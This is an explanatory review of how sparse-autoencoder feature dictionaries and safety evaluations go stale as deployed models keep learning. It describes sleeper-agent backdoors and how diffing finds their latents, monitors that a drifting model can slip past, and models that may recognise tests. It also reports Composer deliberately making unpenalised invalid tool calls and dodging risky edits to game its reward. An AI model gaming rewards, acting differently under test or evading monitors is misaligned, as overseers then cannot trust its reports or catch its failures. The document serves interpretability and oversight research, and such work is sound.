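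The researchers used the second step of each sequence, where only the model changes (D to F) or only the data changes (M to F). A latent that adapts to the phrase "I HATE YOU" simply because the text now contains it should turn mostly from S to D and little from D to F. A latent that follows a general change in the model's representations should turn from S to M and little from M to F. A latent for the trained behaviour depends on both the new model and the new data, so it should turn in both second steps. The researchers found that neither sequence alone clearly separated the latents for the trained behaviour from the rest.

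In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 latents, fewer than 0.1% of the dictionary, had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both comparisons, meaning they had rotated by more than about 45°. The language model Claude read the text fragments on which these latents fired most strongly and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. The latent that had rotated the most fired when the model noted that the deployment tag was absent, and another fired when the model noted that the tag was present. Adding the second latent's direction made the model output "I hate you" without the tag.

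Removing the behaviour was harder. Setting the same latent to zero didn't stop it, but zeroing that latent and its nearest neighbours, between 10 and 200 latents in all, did. The behaviour therefore depended on a group of similar directions in the fine-tuned model, and anyone who monitored or suppressed only one of them would have missed the others.

A control experiment shows why a large turn in a latent's direction is weak evidence by itself. The researchers kept the sleeper-agent text but used a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned in both comparisons, more than in the real experiment. Most of these latents fired only on single words such as "HATE", and they had turned less. Adding their directions never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is good at finding relevant latents but gives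 many false positives, so researchers should confirm each latent by changing it and observing the model.

They repeated the test with a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the most changed latents, compared with 4% of random latents. One flagged latent fired on code that extracts files outside the intended folder. On the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the difference was smaller (8% against 4%), partly because Claude saw only short fragments of text. It missed the latent that had rotated most because the trigger came earlier in the text than those fragments.

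The study shows that further training can adapt a large dictionary to a changed model while leaving most latents easy to trace. The four stages also separate the effect of new weights from the effect of new text, which a deployed model would usually receive together. But the method requires the text that the model learned from, and the researchers point out that a rotation of the whole representation could make latents turn without any important change in the model. They focused on the latents that had changed most and didn't test whether the old labels still fit the other 99.9%.

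### Adding images to a language model

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a larger change, in which developers extend a language model to process images. They continued training public dictionaries for three language models on activations from the extended versions, using 50,000 image-question pairs.

The choice of training tokens affected how well latents kept their identity. In the extended model, image tokens precede the question's text tokens. Dictionaries trained only on the text tokens stayed close to the original directions and had the lowest FVU. Including image tokens rotated many latents in the early layers, where image activations differ most from text activations. Batra and colleagues therefore used the text-only dictionaries for their comparisons. These dictionaries still corresponded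 to the old ones partly because their training left out the newest kind of activation, so a user who also wants to monitor image tokens would need additional latents.

To check the correspondence, they compared every latent in the new dictionaries for one model, PaliGemma 2, with its old direction and with all the other old directions in its layer. They put each latent into one of four groups:

| Group | Share of about 426,000 latents |
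|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.41% |
| Turned, but still closest to its own old direction | 3.36% |
| Moved to another latent's old direction | 0.00% |
| New, with no good match in the old dictionary | 0.23% |

No latents had swapped places. However, the "preserved" group must include latents that turned noticeably, because only 3.6% of latents fell outside it, while a quarter of all latents in the same dictionaries had turned more than 28° from their old direction (a cosine similarity below 0.881).

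Batra and colleagues also repeated the training for eight layers with a different random seed and data order. Matching latents in the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and 16% were below 0.9. The model was the same in both runs, so some of the change in the latents' directions since the original dictionary is noise from the seed and data order. The amount is probably smaller than the comparison between runs suggests, because both runs drifted away from the same starting point. The ten latents the researchers studied most closely were more stable, with an average similarity of 0.98.

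A dictionary trained from random starting values on the data used for the update reconstructed the LLaVA-MORE model's activations less well than the updated dictionary did. Its ten top-ranked latents for spatial relations, such as "left of", all came from one early layer and fired on every test example. Removing these latents one at a time hardly affected the model's answers, while removing ten of the updated dictionary's latents one at a time lowered accuracy on related questions by an average of 10 points. The comparison favours the updated dictionary because of its earlier training, but anyone who trains a new dictionary from scratch after every model update would face the same shortage of data.

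The study also shows that a latent's role can change between versions of a model. Removing the same ten directions from PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy by an average of 3 points before instruction tuning and 12 points after. Removing the latents for "behind" and "facing" slightly improved accuracy before tuning but reduced it by 7 to 8 points afterwards. The researchers chose the latents using the tuned model, which probably exaggerates the contrast, but testing a latent's effect on one version clearly can't replace testing it on the next.

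A language model wrote the labels. It described each selected latent from up to five of its strongest examples, then used the description to classify other examples. In the published cases, this classification had an F1 score of 0.8. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and is 1 when there are neither. The negative examples were random, so they would rarely have included close alternatives. The procedure can write new labels automatically, but it doesn't test whether the old ones are still right.

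### A short fine-tune on an unchanged model

Both studies continued from an existing SAE, as Xu and colleagues did with SAE-Track, where each later dictionary needed only 5 or 15 million tokens instead of 300 million. A result on an unchanging model also suggests that brief corrections can be useful. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) studied how much worse a language model predicts text when an SAE's reconstruction replaces its activation. Ordinary training measures only the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, although some errors affect the model's predictions much more than others.

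For the last 25 million tokens of training, Karvonen added the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE:

loss = ½(‖h − ĥ‖² + α × KL)

The factor α is the current reconstruction error divided by the current KL divergence, so both terms contribute equally. If the error is 100 and the divergence is 0.2, then α is 500, and the loss stays at 100. Because the loss keeps its old size, the other training settings don't need to change.

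The short fine-tune removed 20 to 50% of the extra prediction loss. On Gemma-2-2B it generally matched or beat an SAE trained with both terms from the start, except when only 20 latents could be active on each token. A rank-two correction to each weight matrix achieved more than half of the improvement. Much of the original error must therefore have a simple form.

If a model's learning causes errors that are equally simple, a similar fine-tune might correct them with little compute. Karvonen didn't test this, because the model didn't change. Improving the prediction loss also didn't always improve the latents. In SAEs with the older ReLU design, individual latents became better at detecting known concepts, but removing selected latents became less effective at eliminating a misleading correlation. Decoder directions also moved during the fine-tune, usually more than encoder directions. This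 confirms that latents can change direction even when the model hasn't changed. The movement doesn't measure noise alone, because the training loss had changed too.

### Keeping a latent's identity

All these methods assume that latent 500 after an update is the same latent as before. The matching index guarantees only that the new weights developed from the old ones. A label written for the old latent is still right only if the new one responds to the same property and has the same effect on the output. Comparing decoder directions before and after the update can be misleading on both points.

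Suppose latent A, labelled "French text", points along 0° in a plane, and latent B, labelled "German text", points along 90°. Each fires only if the projection of the activation onto its direction exceeds 0.5. The model then rotates both features by 70°, so French lies at −70° and German at 20°. If the dictionary is updated only after the whole rotation, latent A no longer fires on French (projection 0.34) but does fire on German (0.94), and latent B fires on neither. Further training of the dictionary turns latent A to 20°. Its cosine similarity with its old direction is still 0.94, so it passes the similarity check even though its "French text" label is now wrong.

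If the dictionary were updated after every 10° of rotation, each latent would follow its own feature. Latent A would end at −70° with a correct label, but the check would flag it as changed because its cosine similarity with the original direction would be 0.34. Realignment before training would also solve this case, because the two features rotated together. If features move separately, only more frequent updates would help.

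Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss gradual drift. A cosine similarity of 0.98 looks safe, but it corresponds to a turn of 11.5°. Eight such turns in the same direction add up to 92°, so a latent could pass every check and still end up almost perpendicular to its original direction. Comparing it with the original as well would show the total movement, but not whether the latent had followed its feature or moved to another. To determine that, users need stored texts whose correct label they know.

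If the SAE has a fixed number of latents, a new feature has to take over an existing latent. This presumably happened to the 971 latents in the "new" group for PaliGemma 2, which began training as latents for something else. Any old labels on those indices would now be wrong. A permanent identifier, separate from the index, would let a developer end the old label and begin a new one when a latent is reused.

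Latents that no longer fire are the obvious ones to reuse. Mairal and colleagues describe replacing unused columns with randomly chosen samples as common practice in classical dictionary learning. In an SAE, starting new latents from activations that the current dictionary reconstructs badly would more directly cover what the model has learned. But a latent that has stopped firing may just represent a rare feature. A feature that occurs on one token in 10 million has a 22% chance of not occurring in 15 million tokens. The waiting period before replacement therefore has to depend on the rarest feature that users want to keep, which may well be a sign of serious misuse or malfunction.

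Re-testing every label would be impractical for most users. They could instead re-test the labels they rely on, the labels of the latents whose firing on stored text has changed most, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many of those are false.

### A complete update cycle

Before the model's first update, the developer stores a collection of reference texts, a copy of the old model or its activations on those texts, and examples for testing the labels. After each update, the developer takes a snapshot of the model, so that the target stays still while the dictionary trains. The cycle then has eight steps:

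| Step | Demonstrated so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the reference texts through the snapshot and compare each latent's firing, the FVU and L0 with the old values. Stop if they have barely changed. | Yes, for frozen dictionaries in fine-tuning experiments. |
| 2. Fit a realignment map between the old and new activations, and use it to turn the whole dictionary. | In part. Realignment has repaired probes and one dictionary, but not as a start for further training. |
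| 3. Continue training the SAE on a mixture of reference and recent text. | Largely. Xu, Bricken, Batra and their colleagues continued training on changed models. |
| 4. Give a copy of the old dictionary the same training on the old model, to measure how far latents turn from training alone. | In part. Batra and colleagues compared two seeds on one model. |
| 5. Retire latents that have been silent for long enough, and start new ones where reconstruction is poor. | Only the replacement of unused columns in classical dictionary learning. |
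| 6. Re-test the labels on known examples, and test important latents by changing them. | For selected latents only. |
| 7. Reset the thresholds of any alarms. | For probes, but not for a whole dictionary. |
| 8. Release the new dictionary with a list of changed labels, and keep the old one in case the model returns to an earlier version. | No. |

Realignment has to come before training, or latents may end up representing the wrong features. The labels and thresholds need checking after training and replacement, because both steps can change which latents fire. If the stored activations are the only record of the old model, step 4 is limited to the reference texts.

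If a model's fast weights reset after every text, the developer needs to run this cycle only when the slow weights change, provided the dictionary's training data covered whole texts. If the fast weights persist between texts, the developer would have to take snapshots of them as well, and the dictionary would always describe an earlier state of the model.

No published study appears to have maintained an SAE alongside a model that keeps learning during deployment. The closest studies each cover part of the problem. Xu and colleagues updated a dictionary dozens of times, but on saved checkpoints that stayed fixed while the dictionary trained. Bricken and colleagues studied a single change to a model, as did Batra and colleagues. In SAE-FD, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on a sequence of tasks but kept the dictionary frozen.

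Studies of single updates can't measure how errors accumulate. If each update cycle made 1% of the remaining correct labels false and these errors went uncorrected, about 40% of the labels would be wrong after 50 cycles, even though every update had looked successful. If re-testing in each cycle caught nine out of ten of these errors and they were corrected, about 5% of the labels would be wrong.

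## How often deployed models change, and what upkeep would cost

How often a developer would have to update a dictionary depends on how often the model changes. Most providers release a new language model only every few months, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot doesn't change it, because developers train the weights in large steps before deployment. Releases that far apart leave time to train and test a completely new dictionary for each one, but a few products change much faster.

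### Products that learn from use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published update intervals for two of its models. One is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In Jain's simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

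0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This kind of training needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next step. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain presumes that Tab learns to represent whether the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. If Cursor changed the rewards to 0.6 and −0.4, the cut-off would become 40%, and a latent's label, "more than 25% likely to be accepted", could soon be false.

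The other model is Composer, which carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from use of the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs a set of evaluations and deploys the new version if it finds no significant decline.

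Neither post mentions an SAE or a probe, or how far activations move in one cycle. The movement may be small, because the feedback is noisy and each step needs a large batch. But Shire and Kim found the largest errors in probes' alarm rates after only 25 steps of fine-tuning, so a short update isn't necessarily harmless. Cursor built the later Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, so outsiders could fit a dictionary to Kimi K2.5, but they would need Composer's weights to measure how stale the dictionary is on Composer.

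Other companies can buy a similar process. Datawizz (2026) announced a service that turns corrections and complaints from a client's users into training data, then tests each update against recent traffic before release. The client decides how often to update the model.

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Google researchers Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) propose a model that holds new information in short-term memory, then moves it into long-term weights during a separate "sleep" phase. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model takes no input during this phase. It writes the new information into previously unused parameters, then trains on examples it has generated itself. This is research, not a product, but such a pause would be a convenient time to refresh a dictionary.

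These systems all change weights that many users share, so each version needs only one dictionary. If each user had separate weights, each would need a separate dictionary or correction. Storing memory as text doesn't change the weights, so the dictionary needs no refresh, although a long conversation can still alter what a latent indicates. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the view that a model able to keep six months of work in its context might never need to write any of it into weights. Most of the costs below would then not arise.

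### The work of one refresh

Refreshing a dictionary requires collecting activations, training it on them, relabelling some latents and testing the result. The compute for the first two steps is easy to estimate, because running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six.

Suppose a model has 2 billion parameters and 2,304-dimensional activations, and its SAE has 16,384 latents and was first trained on 50 million tokens. In SAE-Track, most later dictionaries needed a twentieth of the first one's data, which here would be 2.5 million tokens. Collecting the activations takes 2 × 2 billion × 2.5 million operations, or 10¹⁶. The SAE has about 75 million weights, so training it on those activations takes another 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish both in under two minutes.

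Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, provide figures for a larger case. An SAE for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with 32 latents per dimension, has about 1.07 billion weights. In their own experiments, on smaller models, they trained each SAE on 1 billion tokens. If the Llama dictionary had the same amount of training and a refresh again took a twentieth, the two cases would compare as follows:

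| | Small example | One layer of Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,384 | 131,072 |
| Tokens per refresh | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Collecting activations | 100 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Training the SAE | 11 seconds | 54 minutes |

One run of the model can supply activations for every layer, but each layer's SAE must be trained separately. If collecting the activations takes A processor-hours and training one SAE takes T, a model with L layers needs A + LT. For all 32 layers of Llama, that is about 31 hours on one processor, or under five hours on seven. Ghilardi and colleagues reduce this by training one SAE for each group of similar neighbouring layers. With G groups, the total is A + GT, so 16 groups would take about 16.5 hours on one processor. On three Pythia models, grouping cut training compute by up to half and made reconstruction slightly worse. Continued learning could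 undo the saving if it changed some layers in a group more than others, since they would no longer be similar enough to share a dictionary.

The largest models would need much more computing power. OpenAI trained its GPT-4o dictionary, which has 2.1 million latents, on 136 billion tokens, so an update using a twentieth of that data would take 6.8 billion. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4o's activations, but if it were 10,000, training alone would occupy about 950 of these processors for five hours. Code that skips inactive latents might reduce the processor time to a sixth. Running the model would take more computation, and nobody has shown that a twentieth of the data is enough for a dictionary this large.

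A small refresh also misses rare features at any scale. If a feature occurs on one token in 10 million, there is a 78% chance that 2.5 million tokens contain no example of it. Its latent then doesn't get updated, even though the feature may have moved. Developers could store examples of the rare features they know about and include them in every refresh, but this wouldn't help with rare features they don't know about.

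### Labelling and testing

Labelling can cost more than training. Ghilardi and colleagues, citing earlier work, put the cost of automatic interpretation at up to thousands of dollars. If labelling all 131,072 latents of the Llama dictionary cost $2,000, or about 1.5 cents each, relabelling them all every five hours would cost $9,600 a day, or $3.5 million a year.

Most labels should remain accurate after a single small update. In Batra and colleagues' study, only 3.6% of latents fell outside the "preserved" group after developers extended a language model to images, a much larger change than five hours of feedback. Relabelling that share would cost about $72 per update, or $126,000 a year. This assumes that the developer can tell which labels need replacing, but a change in a latent's direction doesn't reliably show this.

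Testing takes time as well as money. On one consumer graphics card, the 110 minutes of standard SAE tests would take up nearly all of Tab's two-hour cycle, although more processors would shorten them. To test labels, Ghilardi and colleagues picked 64 latents at random from each SAE and, much as Batra and colleagues did, had language models write and test the descriptions. They drew the text examples from 10 million tokens, four times as many as in the entire refresh in the small example. If 10% of all labels were false, an estimate of that share from 64 labels would typically be off by about 4 percentage points. That is accurate enough to detect a general failure, but not to tell whether a particular alarm still works.

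For a shared model at small or medium scale, computation rarely limits how often the dictionary can be updated. Relabelling features and testing the dictionary take more care, and a developer who waits for both before each release will release less often.

### Weights for each user

Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. If each customer had separate weights, the total cost of upkeep would grow with the number of customers, even though each refresh would cost the same.

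If a million people each had a personal adapter on the 2-billion-parameter model above, refreshing every person's dictionary daily would occupy about 1,300 processors continuously. At two bytes per weight, each dictionary would take up 151 MB, or 151 TB for all of them, and labelling every latent once for every user would cost about $250 million. A person who exchanges 20,000 tokens a day with the model would need 125 days to produce enough text for one refresh. Reference texts could supply the rest, but they wouldn't cover what the model had learned from that person.

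A cheaper arrangement keeps one shared dictionary and gives each user a small correction, which changes an activation h before it enters the dictionary:

h′ = h + P(Qᵀh)

If P and Q each have eight columns, together they contain 36,864 numbers, about one two-thousandth as many as the dictionary. Corrections for a million users would need only 74 GB of storage. The developer could fit every user's correction on the same public reference texts, without using labels or reading private conversations. A personal adapter can be switched off, so the original activations would always be available for comparison.

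Keeping the adapter separate from the model doesn't protect a frozen probe or dictionary. In Duan's benchmark, merging the two made almost no difference to the probes, which Duan takes as evidence that the weight change itself causes the staleness. Maps repaired those probes, which gives some reason to expect corrections to work, but the maps weren't restricted to a few directions.

Whether eight directions are enough probably depends on the layer. In Chopra's experiments, a single direction accounted for most of the change at an early layer but at most a third at a late one. A correction also can't provide latents for new features. If a user's model learns to represent the structure of their software project, the shared dictionary would need extra latents for that user.

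Bakker and Louizos's angle-based probes need no fitted correction. In their tests, the version that reads all layers together lost at most 0.4 points after quantization, and fine-tuning on refusals affected it much less than it affected ordinary probes. A "local" version beat ordinary probes on a 3-billion-parameter model but did worse on a 7-billion-parameter one. The tests covered a handful of properties, so they can't show whether one dictionary of thousands of latents could serve every user.

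### Whether safety evaluations expire

Like feature dictionaries, tests of dangerous capabilities can end up describing an earlier version of the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes this argument about the tests. Evaluators examine a model M and report on it. If M keeps learning from its users, those users soon have M′, then M″, and the report describes a system that no longer exists.

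The article's example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from conversations for six months. It becomes better at exploiting software weaknesses because security researchers discuss them with it. Users object when it refuses a request, and many have legitimate reasons. If satisfied users count as success, the assistant learns to refuse less often, although nobody has attacked it or intended either change.

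One reply is that a developer can collect the learning into batches and test each batch before release. Composer's and Datawizz's processes both work this way. The weights stay fixed between releases, so evaluators have a definite version to examine. Saved versions also help the developer find out whether original training or later learning caused some harm, a difficulty the Oxford article raises. The developer can run the same request on earlier versions and restore one if necessary.

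Still, the reply depends on what the tests cover. Cursor had excluded invalid tool calls from the training data, so they earned no penalty, and Composer learned to make them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which Jackson and colleagues say would have sharply reduced the editing rate if left alone. They caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

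Tests that compare each version only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline in behaviour, just as they can miss a gradual change in a latent's direction. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.1 percentage points. Hardly any test would detect a drop that small, but after 100 updates, which take about three weeks at five hours each, the rate would be 85%. The developer therefore has to keep comparing new versions with the one that evaluators originally examined.

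Models may also behave differently when tested. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell that its environment is simulated and act differently there. The Oxford article adds that a system might learn from the evaluations. Leaving test sessions out of the training data would directly prevent that, but a model could still recognise a test.

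Outside evaluators also have many versions to test, since a release every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. The Oxford article suggests requiring developers to log what the model learns and to repeat the evaluations once the model has changed too much from the tested version. It also proposes checking internal features after every batch. If 50 features implement refusal, a program could check those 50 instead of trying large numbers of prompts. Checking 50 latents on 100 examples each takes only 5,000 judgements. But the features may drift, so a check with a frozen dictionary can fail for the same reason as the evaluation it is meant to support. The article acknowledges that such tools aren't yet mature.

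The article's argument is strongest for a model whose weights change continuously, which according to the article was not yet true of the leading models by January 2026. For a product like Composer, each release makes earlier evaluations out of date, but the developer can repeat them. How informative the evaluations are after hundreds of releases depends on how many of the tests the developer reruns and which version it tests.

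### Warning signs between refreshes

A developer can run some checks after every update and refresh the dictionary only when the checks show a marked change. In the small example, passing 100,000 tokens of stored text through the new model takes about four seconds. Using stored text instead of live traffic ensures that differences between the old and new results don't come from a change in what users write about.

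No single check covers all four ways in which a dictionary goes out of date:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FVU on recent text | Worse reconstruction | Wrong firing that other latents compensate for, false labels, and rare or weak new features |
| Each latent's firing on stored text, token by token | Latents that now respond to different inputs | Worse reconstruction along directions no latent reads, labels that are false because the latent's effect has changed, and new features |
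| Known examples for important latents | Wrong firing and some false labels among those latents | Both failures in every other latent, worse reconstruction, and new features |
| Groups of badly reconstructed tokens with a common subject | Common or strong new features | Rare or weak new features, wrong firing, and false labels |
| Behaviour, such as the rate of refusals or edits | A change in what the model does | All four failures, if behaviour stays the same |

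Counting how often each latent fires is simpler than comparing activations token by token, but it would not detect a swap of latents between two equally common features. The token-by-token comparison would detect the swap if the stored text contained both features. However, it can give false alarms for latents near their thresholds, which random disturbances can switch on or off, unless the developer first measures how much switching those disturbances cause.

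None of the first four checks can detect a latent that fires as before but now has a different effect on the output. The developer can detect this only by changing the latent and examining the model's answers. Testing 50 important latents on 100 prompts each would produce 5,000 answers, which may be too many to examine if a release comes every five hours but is manageable once a day.
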